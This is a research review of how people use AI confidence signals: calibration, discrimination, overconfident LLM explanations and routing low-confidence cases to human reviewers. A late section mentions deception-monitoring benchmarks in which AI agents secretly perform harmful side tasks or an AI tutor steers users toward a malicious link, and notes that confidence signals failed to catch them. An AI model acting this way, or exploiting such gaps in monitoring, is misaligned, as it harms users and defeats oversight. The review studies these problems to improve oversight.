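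The task also favoured collaboration. Participants were lay people, but judging dot displays doesn't require expertise, and their unaided accuracy was more than twice the 25% expected from guessing. If the simulated AI's errors fell on trials at random, as the formula assumes, people were just as accurate on the trials it got wrong as on the rest. Where people and models find the same cases hard, an AI with the same AUC would help less.

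Real classifiers offer a partial check on the formula. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* paired people's answers to distorted photographs with the outputs of 20 image classifiers. For each pair, a rule chose the answer from whichever of the two was right more often at its stated level of confidence. The rule's accuracy correlated at 0.92 with the formula's predictions. This supports the formula for confidence that doesn't come from a perfect bell curve, but because the rule made the final choices, the result doesn't show whether people would choose as well.

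### What readers recover from a model's prose

The dot assistants displayed their confidence as a number, but language models usually give only an answer and an explanation, so the reader has to infer how sure the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones remains in readers' judgments of its confidence.

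The experiments used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and GPT-4o on short trivia questions. They measured the models' internal confidence from token probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation. They estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's confidence.

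The second experiment had 179 new participants and changed the explanations so that the models said they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three lengths, regardless of their internal confidence. The researchers then kept only the responses where the wording matched the internal confidence: "not sure" for low values, "somewhat sure" for middle ones and "sure" for high ones. The last column of the table shows the result.

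| Model | Model's own AUC | Readers' AUC, ordinary explanations | Readers' AUC, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence contained much more information, but the explanations conveyed little of it. Under the bell-curve model, a reader who wanted to catch 90% of GPT-3.5's errors using its ordinary explanations would also have to check 83% of its right answers. That falls to 71% with matched wording and 63% with the internal confidence itself.

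Readers were also miscalibrated. For GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error was 0.264 for readers of ordinary explanations and 0.104 for the model. Part of this gap comes from the choice of questions. To cover all levels of confidence, the researchers included more low-confidence questions than usual, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63% to 55% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 63%. A reader who knew GPT-4o's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident on these questions. This objection doesn't apply to the loss of discrimination, because a general belief about a model's accuracy doesn't help a reader rank its answers.

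Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had nine words and gave no reasons. Average AUC was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the shortest, and there was moderate statistical evidence that length did not affect it. Both figures are low because the wording in this comparison was unrelated to the model's real confidence.

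### How far matched wording helps

The improvement from matched wording comes from a simulation on existing responses. No participant used a model that consistently said "not sure" when its confidence was low, so participants could not learn that the phrase was informative. The simulation may therefore understate the benefit.

The method also overstates the improvement because Steyvers and colleagues chose the boundaries between low, middle and high confidence to give the best results on the same responses they used to measure it. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.69 with the chosen boundaries but averaged 0.65 over all the boundaries they tried, which is still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results (0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2).

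In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's. Their answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence, although they were better at recognising which answers to doubt. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

The formula for joint accuracy explains why. Steyvers and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people without specialist knowledge get 35% of such questions right. If such a person recovered all of GPT-3.5's discrimination and used it perfectly, their accuracy would rise only from 55% to about 57%. Participants in the dot experiment were right more than half the time alone, so they had a useful alternative answer. An overseer who can look up an answer or ask a specialist has one too, and could benefit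 from matched wording even if the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study didn't.

All three models are several generations old, and current models may phrase their answers differently. Steyvers and colleagues offer two untested explanations for the overconfident prose. Training on human preferences may favour long, persuasive explanations because people like them, and a model that has already produced an answer may tend to continue with text that supports it. Both tendencies could persist as models become more accurate.

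### Reporting discrimination to users

An overseer who sees a clear confidence figure may still not know whether to rely on it. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, therefore argue that AI systems should report how well their confidence has separated right answers from wrong ones. A system might state 80% confidence in an answer and add that, on this kind of task, its confidence has usually been higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

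Lee and colleagues begin with research on people working in pairs. In a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, two observers judged which of two displays contained the odd pattern and discussed their disagreements. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member, and a model in which they shared their confidence fitted the results well. When one observer was much worse than the other, the pair did worse than its better member. Later work found that pairs gained more when their members' confidence better separated right answers from wrong. Lee and colleagues conclude that sharing confidence helps only if the confidence is informative, and that a user needs to know whether it is.

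They recognise that few users would understand a raw statistic, so they suggest a scale like a thermometer, running from no discrimination to high discrimination, with a sentence explaining it. Alternatively, before starting work, users could spend five to ten minutes watching one AI with good discrimination and one with poor. They also suggest that an outside monitor may be more reliable than the system's own report.

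A discrimination score would help users identify a system like model A, whose confidence never changes, but it would not help them interpret the confidence of a system like model C. Models B and C both have an AUC of 0.83, but C's answers at a stated 70% confidence are right only 45% of the time. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives an extreme example of a participant who states 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect, yet a user who knew only that would have no reason to reject an answer at 99%. A short table of how often past answers were right at each level of confidence would show both discrimination and calibration. The ideal person in Li and Steyvers's model knows these rates.

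Lee and colleagues present no data and say that the proposal needs testing, including whether it adds anything to reporting accuracy alone. The dot experiment varied discrimination but left people to discover it from feedback, so it doesn't test the proposal. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* comes closer to testing it, with two preregistered experiments using seven artificial advisers who differed in accuracy, calibration and discrimination. Participants learned about the advisers from feedback after each trial, and in the second experiment they could also read descriptions of each adviser. As the title indicates, people adapted to the advisers but did not use their advice optimally.

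The second experiment also told participants about their own past behaviour, so a difference between the two experiments would not show the effect of telling people how well an adviser's confidence separates right answers from wrong. A direct test would give two groups the same advice, confidence figures and accuracy information, and tell only one group how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong. No published experiment appears to have made that comparison.

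## Experiments that vary calibration and the way confidence is shown

An overseer can make full use of Model C's confidence only after learning that the model is right 45% of the time when it states 70%. Several experiments have distorted an AI's stated confidence to test how much this harms people's decisions and whether they learn to correct for it.

### An AI whose confidence is ten points off

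Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more, without learning the correct answers.

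In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people during practice whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and showed them the correct answers to the practice photographs. The table gives the gain in accuracy over participants' own first answers, in percentage points.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed the miscalibration, no help | Gain, no help | Noticed it, with help | Gain, with help |
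|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 6.5 | 76% | 7.0 |
| 70% | – | 11.9 | – | 12.5 |
| 80% | 26% | 7.2 | 74% | 8.0 |

Working alone, people were right about 65% of the time, so accepting all of the AI's advice would have added only 5 points. The group with the calibrated AI gained 12 points, so its members must have been good at choosing when to switch. Raising or lowering the AI's average confidence by ten points removed about two-fifths of that gain. People accepted more wrong answers from the overconfident AI and rejected more right answers from the underconfident one.

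Without help, most people thought the miscalibrated AIs' confidence was about right. Even seeing the correct answers to ten questions would not have told them much, because an AI that is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time. The researchers' statement probably accounts for most of the effect in the second experiment.

Knowing about the miscalibration hardly improved the results. People who knew the AI was overconfident accepted fewer of its wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones. They also trusted its accuracy less, although its accuracy was the same in every group. The warning may have encouraged this, because its example described an AI that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a stated 80% would have put the AI at 60%, below their own 65%, and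 kept their own answer. But the example can't explain why people also underused the AI they knew to be underconfident. Li and colleagues think that distrust of the confidence figures spread to the answers.

The design fixed only each AI's accuracy and average confidence, so the groups may also have differed in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Learning a distorted scale

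Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, removed that doubt by keeping the separation the same and changing only the scale. On each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched moving dots for one second, saw an AI's pick for the most common colour and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. They found out the answer immediately after each judgement. Because the colours were equally common, the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

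The AI was right half the time. Its confidence followed the bell curves described earlier, with the means for right and wrong answers four standard deviations apart. On any of the four scales, an ideal observer could tell whether an answer was right about 97% of the time. The overconfident scale raised every figure by a constant amount in log-odds, the underconfident scale lowered every figure by a constant amount, and the reversed scale gave wrong answers the higher figures.

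| Scale | Median confidence when right | Median when wrong | Best cut-off | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 73% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 27% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with the overconfident and underconfident scales as with the standard one. They can't have been taking the numbers literally. Someone who believed the overconfident AI whenever it stated more than 50%, and guessed at exactly 50%, would have been right on about 75% of trials, whereas participants were right on 87%.

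Even the standard scale was not calibrated, because its figures were much too close to 50%. Answers given 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time. So people who did well with this scale had also learned to read the numbers differently.

Li and Steyvers modelled this learning with two quantities that change after each trial. If c is the stated confidence and v is the chance of being right that a person reads into it, then

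logit v = b + w × logit c

Here b is a general tendency to trust the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence. A person believes the AI when v is above 50%, so their cut-off is at logit c = −b/w. The average starting values gave a cut-off of about 30%, so people began by accepting answers that the AI rated as probably wrong. After 50 trials, the average values gave cut-offs of about 48% on the standard scale, 66% on the overconfident one and 29% on the underconfident one, all fairly close to the best possible.

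The reversed scale was much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% of each other group. Those who succeeded ended with a clearly negative w, meaning that they trusted low confidence more than high. The others ended with a w of about zero, so they had stopped using confidence but had not learned to reverse it. Yates's investor could make a fortune from forecasts that run backwards, but only by learning to reverse them, which many participants did not manage.

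Conditions were unusually good for learning. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so each trial gave participants clear evidence of how confidence related to correctness. Participants also had no judgement of their own to defend.

### Labels that fit some answers and not others

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger effect of what they call calibration. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles, and people in a pilot study were right on about 26%.

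The researchers called a label calibrated if it was "high" on right advice or "low" on wrong advice. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had reversed labels, and five had "medium" labels. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with reversed labels.

This definition differs from the usual one, which applies to sets of answers. An AI that is right on 80% of its high-confidence answers may be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, yet this definition would count one in five of those answers as miscalibrated. The experiment varied something closer to discrimination, since confidence was always higher for correct advice in one set of puzzles and always higher for wrong advice in the other.

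The result is still evidence of how people read confidence. Participants tended to follow advice labelled "high" and ignore advice labelled "low", whether or not the label fitted. They had little chance of learning when to trust the labels, because the labels fitted eight times and misled seven times, and no rule distinguished the two cases. But the labels may not account for all of the 18-point difference. The two sets contained different puzzles in a fixed order, and Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty or learning could have affected the comparison.

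Participants also rated the advice's usefulness on a four-point scale. Advice with fitting labels scored only slightly higher than advice with misleading ones (2.21 versus 2.09), while high-confidence advice scored well above low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87). A developer who relied on such ratings would have more reason to make an AI sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.

### Calibrated numbers that people underweight

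A calibrated number helps only if people give it the right weight. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested a correction based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A probability p has the weight

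w(p) = pᵞ / [pᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ]^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value that an international survey found for people in the United States, a 90% probability counts as 79% and a 10% probability as 17%. The correction applies roughly the reverse of this function before showing the number. A calibrated 80% appears as about 94%, and 20% as about 13%, in the hope that people will act as if they had seen 80% and 20%.

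In one experiment, 150 people saw a neural network's probability of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers, saw the probability that a borrower would repay, and rated how likely they were to approve the loan. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. The researchers compared five displays: the network's raw probabilities, calibrated ones, both of these with the correction applied, and a control that showed the same kind of figures as the corrected, calibrated display but paired them with random outcomes.

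Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's actions followed the predictions. Adding the correction to the calibrated figures raised the correlation significantly in both experiments. People's ratings of their trust in the model were lower for the control but didn't differ significantly among the other displays.

The finding about calibration is weak evidence that people don't need calibration. The network was only slightly miscalibrated, and recalibrating it improved its Brier score by 0.011 for rain and 0.005 for loans. With 30 to 35 people seeing each display, the experiments were unlikely to detect the effect of such a small change.

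The finding about the correction has a different limitation. A higher correlation means that people followed the model more closely, but not that they made better decisions, because following a poor model more closely would also raise the correlation.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) did measure accuracy, and found that exaggerated confidence can improve it. It used the same four tasks as the alignment tests described earlier: paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale and could then change their answer. They knew that the advice was about 80% accurate but didn't learn which answers were right. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

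People left their answer unchanged about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would respond to advice and by how much, then used it to find a better way to display confidence. The new display kept the AI's recommended answer but raised the stated confidence and set a minimum well above 50%. They tested it on 200 people in the United States and 100 in the United Kingdom, about half of whom saw the original figures. Final accuracy was significantly higher among those who saw the exaggerated figures (p = .009 for both countries combined). Among the British participants, the difference was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

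Some simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose a person is right with probability h and the AI with probability θ, and the person switches to the AI's answer in a share s of their disagreements, without regard to who is right. Their final accuracy is then

h + s(θ − h)

For paintings, people were right 64% of the time and the AI's advice was right 90% of the time, so each 10-point increase in switching to the advice adds 2.6 points of accuracy. For the census task, people were right 70% of the time and the advice 78%, so the same increase adds only 0.8 points. If the AI were less accurate than the person, more switching would lower accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues also found larger gains on the two tasks where the advice was more accurate.

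The formula helps explain why exaggeration worked here but failed in Li and colleagues' experiment with ten-point shifts, even though both experiments included city photographs and neither gave feedback during the main task. Here, the advice about cities was right 87% of the time, compared with 71% for people alone. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the figures were 70% and 65%, so people had little to gain from switching to the advice more often and much to lose from switching less carefully.

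Exaggeration therefore compensates for people who give good advice too little weight. Human-aligned calibration suggests that calibrated figures may also fall short because they fit badly with what people already know. Calibration is still useful, because working out how much to exaggerate requires knowing the true probabilities and how people misread them. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their display can mislead users and say that the method isn't ready for practical use. They didn't test experts or study how people adapt over time, and the dot experiment suggests that users with regular feedback would learn to discount inflated figures.

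### People's confidence in their own answers

An overseer who compares an AI's confidence with their own needs both to be on the same scale. But seeing the AI's confidence can change how confident the overseer is.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people judge from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants worked alone on 40 profiles, then with an AI on 40, then alone on 40 more. They were right about 64% of the time unaided. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

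While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own first answers moved closer to the AI's average, although their accuracy didn't change. Their confidence was still closer in the last stage, after the AI was removed. The shift was weaker among participants who learned the correct answer after each profile, and by the last stage their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. The AI's role made no detectable difference to the shift, which occurred even when the AI made every final decision and people only watched.

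This made calibration worse for most participants. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its average confidence took them further from their own accuracy. The same movement improved calibration for the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI. At first, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation disappeared once the AI was introduced.

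The drift could also make a rule that accepts whichever party is more confident less effective. If a person who is right 64% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time both state about 80% confidence, comparing their confidence hardly helps in choosing between them. In the groups that used this rule, people with worse calibration had lower joint accuracy (a correlation of −0.43).

Everyone in this experiment worked with an AI in the middle stage, so practice might account for part of the change. The preprint *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) has a better comparison, because all its participants saw the same AI, but the confidence it showed varied between them. In the experiment, 300 novices stated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the answer to each, then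 judged 100 more and saw the AI's prediction after each judgment, and finally took a test with neither feedback nor AI.

The AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them below 10% or above 90%. A third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

| Display | Reliability of the AI's figures | People's reliability before | Change by the final test |
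|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.036 | 0.063 | −0.020 |
| Recalibrated | 0.005 | 0.062 | almost none |
| Category only | – | 0.067 | almost none |

Only the miscalibrated display improved people's calibration. The novices were right about 70% of the time but gave probabilities near 0% or 100% for almost half the cells. The miscalibrated display was cautious, so the certainty it showed was closer to what their own accuracy justified. The recalibrated display showed more certainty, which only a much better judge could justify.

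People who saw the cautious display became less certain in general, but they didn't learn which cells were hard. Their ability to tell blasts from other cells improved no more than in the other groups, and a further analysis found no sign that they had learned to match their certainty to individual cells.

This is the same drift towards the AI's level of confidence, but here it happened to help. Calibration is still useful to someone who is using the AI to decide about a particular cell, since the recalibrated figure is a better estimate of the chance that the cell is a blast. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the calibrated probability available for decisions and openly labelling any softened version used for teaching.

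A more direct approach is to show people their own record. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, compared three ways of calibrating people's confidence in their own answers. The 241 participants again predicted incomes, but without an AI. One group had to explain why their answer might be wrong before stating their confidence, and another bet coins on each answer. The third group made 20 practice predictions, learned after each one whether they had been over- or underconfident, and then saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence. The first and third methods improved calibration, but betting didn't. People who received no help had the worst calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in those two groups rated theirs.

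In a further experiment, 57 people had the practice session with the chart and 60 did not. All then worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. When they disagreed with the AI, people with the training more often followed whichever of the two was more confident. They rejected fewer of the AI's right answers and had higher final accuracy, but they accepted its wrong answers about as often as the untrained group.

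Comparing confidence more consistently does harm when the AI's confidence is misleading. Trained people made more errors than untrained ones when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. A well-calibrated AI still produces some of these cases, but its confidence should be a good guide more often than not, so Ma and colleagues expect the training to do more good than harm with such an AI. With a badly calibrated AI, the training could make people follow misleading confidence figures more consistently.

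Practice may explain part of the improvement. Trained participants had seen the answers to 20 extra profiles, and they were already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's advice. But in the study without an AI, accuracy also rose in the two groups that had no such practice, perhaps because questions about confidence made people think harder.

### When experience can correct a scale

People in Li and Steyvers' experiment corrected for the distortion in the AI's confidence scale because it was large and consistent and they saw the result of every trial. Few overseers work in these conditions. Smaller distortions take much longer to detect, even for someone who keeps perfect records. If answers given with 80% confidence are right only 70% of the time, an overseer needs the outcomes of about 140 such answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. This is many times more than the practice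 sessions described above provided, but a developer can easily collect them from a log of past answers.

Overseers also need to see outcomes across the whole confidence scale. If they check only low-confidence answers, they don't learn how accurate the rest are, but they could find out by also checking a few high-confidence answers at random.

People who have learned to correct for an AI's confidence scale can make new errors when the scale changes. None of these experiments changed the scale partway through, but the effect can be estimated from the dot experiment's figures. Suppose someone has learned to believe the overconfident AI only when its confidence is above 73%, the best cut-off for that AI, and the developer then replaces it with the standard version. Half of the new AI's right answers have confidence below 73%, so a person who keeps the old cut-off will reject them. Their accuracy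 would fall from about 97% to 75% until they learned the new scale, even though the new AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the old AI's did.

Feedback on one's own answers seems less effective than feedback on an AI's. The blood-cell novices who saw only categories were told the correct answer for 100 cells, yet their calibration was no better at the final test than during that training. Ma and colleagues' participants improved after only 20 predictions, but they also saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. The table of an AI's past results suggested earlier would make the same comparison for the AI, and the developer could update it whenever the model changed.

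## Trials in which confidence decides what a human reviews

In the experiments described so far, a person saw every question and decided how to use the AI's confidence. Routing replaces that decision with a rule that accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is high and sends the case to a person when it is low. Reviewers don't need to learn the AI's confidence scale and may never see the figure. But they get the cases the AI is least confident about, and they improve the result only if they do better than the AI on those cases.

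### How a routing rule works

Developers usually build and test a routing rule in four steps:

1. They collect cases with known correct answers, record the AI's answer and confidence and at least one person's answer for each, and set some of the cases aside.
2. They recalibrate the AI's confidence on the remaining cases.
3. They try different thresholds on those cases and keep the one that gives the most right answers when people handle everything below it. (An organisation that knows what checks and errors cost would choose the threshold by cost instead.)
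4. They apply the recalibration and the threshold, unchanged, to the cases they set aside, combine the two sets of answers, and compare the result with the AI alone.

Recalibration usually keeps confidence values in the same order, so it affects which cases a human reviews mainly when several tasks share one threshold, or when the routing rule compares the AI's confidence with a person's.

The gain from routing has a simple formula:

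gain in accuracy = share of cases routed × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on them)

Model B is right on 45% of its 300 low-confidence answers. If people get 60% of those questions right, sending the questions to them raises overall accuracy by 0.3 × 0.15, or 4.5 percentage points. If people get only 40% right, it lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, however good those people are at easier questions. Model A's confidence never changes, so a rule based on it can only pick cases at random, and people would have to be right more than 80% of the time to raise accuracy.

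Random routing is therefore a useful benchmark. *System Switch* (2026) used it to test fast decision models that pass their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. Routing by confidence beat random routing only for models whose confidence was informative. When the reasoning model was weaker than the fast one, routing by confidence still beat random routing but never beat the fast model alone.

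### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. Trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI rater from Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with that verdict. The researchers also recruited 475 people online to check the same sentences without the AI's help, and used the majority rating for each sentence as the human answer.

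| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Unaided people | 80.6% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the low-confidence sentences, where the AI's accuracy fell by 27 points and theirs by 9. Those sentences were 15% of the total but accounted for nearly half of the AI's errors. Sending these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, significantly above the AI alone (p = .012).

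Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to overstate it. However, other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, and a later round with new human ratings reached 90.3% at the 62% threshold. The gain therefore doesn't depend on that one threshold, but all the rounds used the same sentences and AI verdicts.

### Which kinds of help hurt

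The AI's work on a sentence may help a reviewer even when its verdict is unreliable. Jain and colleagues showed nine groups different parts of that work, while a tenth worked unaided. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 routed sentences. The 45% figure is derived from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
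| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Evidence without conclusions was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but made people much less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing only the AI's overall verdict and confidence also caused significant overreliance, even though its confidence on these sentences never exceeded 62%. Neither search results without selected quotes nor a pair of AI arguments for opposite verdicts made a clear difference.

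The researchers then collected more ratings with the evidence display to use majority votes. Routing to these raters gave 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided people. But this round was open to anyone who had taken part before, so some of the difference probably came from practice. In the later round, when all groups came from the same pool of practised raters, routing reached 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with evidence.

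Practice also changed how the displays affected accuracy. Unaided raters' accuracy on the routed sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, and showing raters evidence no longer improved it significantly. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided raters. A display that suits beginners may therefore need to change as they improve.

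### Nine datasets and a stronger AI

Jain and colleagues' result is better than usual for this field. A meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), cited in *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to Jain and colleagues, it also found that teams are more likely to outperform both the people and the AI alone when the people are better than the AI. Routing can create that condition by picking out the cases where people are better. Without routing, even the assisted fact-checkers didn't outperform the AI.

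In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether routing works as well elsewhere. They assembled nine datasets covering general and expert knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour, and collected answers from 420 people. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the average figure it stated when giving its most common answer. The researchers dropped one dataset from the routing test because the model got 98.3% of it right. They recalibrated the model's confidence and set the routing thresholds on 634 questions, then tested the resulting rules on 952 others.

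| Dataset | AI alone | People (majority) | Best routing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (fact-finding) | 86.7% | 69.4% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science) | 68.2% | 44.3% | 69.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 81.7% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 57.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| All eight datasets | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. Routing changed nothing on the other six datasets. FACTS Search is the dataset most like Jain and colleagues' task, because people could look up the answers.

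Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only 5.4% power to detect a gain of 0.4 points. At the usual significance threshold, a test gives a positive result 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the study could hardly distinguish this gain from none. The estimated gain is also slightly optimistic because it comes from the best of three routing rules on the test questions. The researchers add that their participants were not experts, that they tested only one AI model, and that it may have seen some of these public questions in training. Experts might have added much more on questions about advanced science.

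### Three causes of the small gain

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a rule that sent people exactly the questions the AI got wrong would have raised accuracy by 8.9 points. The accuracy gap and shared errors limited that maximum, and weak discrimination kept the actual rule's gain far below it. The published accuracy figures for each dataset allow a rough estimate of how much each cause mattered.

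| Assumption | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| People as accurate as the AI, unrelated errors, perfect routing | 18 |
| People's actual accuracy, unrelated errors, perfect routing | 12 |
| People's actual answers, perfect routing | 8.9 |
| People's actual answers, actual routing | 0.4 |

The accuracy gap lowers the possible gain by about 6 points, and shared errors lower it by about 3. ("Unrelated" here means unrelated within each dataset.) Imperfect routing removes almost all of the rest. The sizes of these effects depend partly on the order in which the causes are considered. No real measure of confidence would reach 8.9 points.

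Recalibrated confidence separated the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.81 over the whole benchmark, but this partly reflected differences in accuracy between datasets. Accuracy ranged from 19% on one dataset to 87% on another, and knowing only which dataset each question came from was enough to reach an AUC of about 0.72. These differences were no use for routing, because Xu and colleagues set thresholds separately for each dataset or group of datasets.

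The AI was right on only 37.7% of 122 test questions chosen because its confidence was low, so its confidence did help identify likely errors. But people's majority answers were right on only 35.2% of them, so sending all these questions to people would have lowered accuracy. People and the AI often failed on different questions, and always knowing which to trust would have raised accuracy to 53.3%. Low AI confidence alone wasn't enough to decide this, because it didn't indicate which questions people would get right.

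Discrimination was near chance on the deception datasets, in which people and the AI read transcripts of an AI assistant's behaviour and judged whether it was suspicious. In SHADE-Arena, for example, some AI agents secretly carried out a harmful second task alongside their assigned one. Xu and colleagues tried 19 measures of confidence and 20 recalibrated versions on 306 transcripts, and every AUC was close to 0.50. For agreement among sampled answers, recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.255 to 0.052 but left the AUC at 0.514, so the recalibrated signal was much like Model A's.

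These were also some of the tasks where people had most to add. On SHADE-Arena, either the people or the AI, but not both, were right in about 60% of cases, which implies that people could have corrected the AI on about 22%. Routing by confidence corrected none of these. Xu and colleagues suggest routing by the kind of case instead. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, such as an AI tutor steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. This pattern comes from few cases, and nobody has tested a routing rule based on it.

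### Overreliance on routed cases

Routing is useful only if people correct the AI's mistakes rather than repeat its answers. Xu and colleagues showed 46 people the AI's two most likely answers to the low-confidence questions, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

| | Unaided people | People shown the top two answers | Difference |
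|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = .006) |
| AI's own answer wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = .213) |

Xu and colleagues read this asymmetry as overreliance. The asymmetry alone is weak evidence of that, because almost any display of the AI's answers will help more when they are right. People also did no worse than unaided when the AI was wrong, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters clearly did worse. Better evidence is that people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. They were right 22.0% of the time when they did so and 28.9% of the time when they rejected it.

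A second kind of help hid the AI's mistakes from people altogether. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and passed the rest to people. The final answers to all the deception questions were wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the case into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A model can be confident about every part of a case because it has misunderstood what the case is about, and a confidence threshold then sends almost nothing to people.

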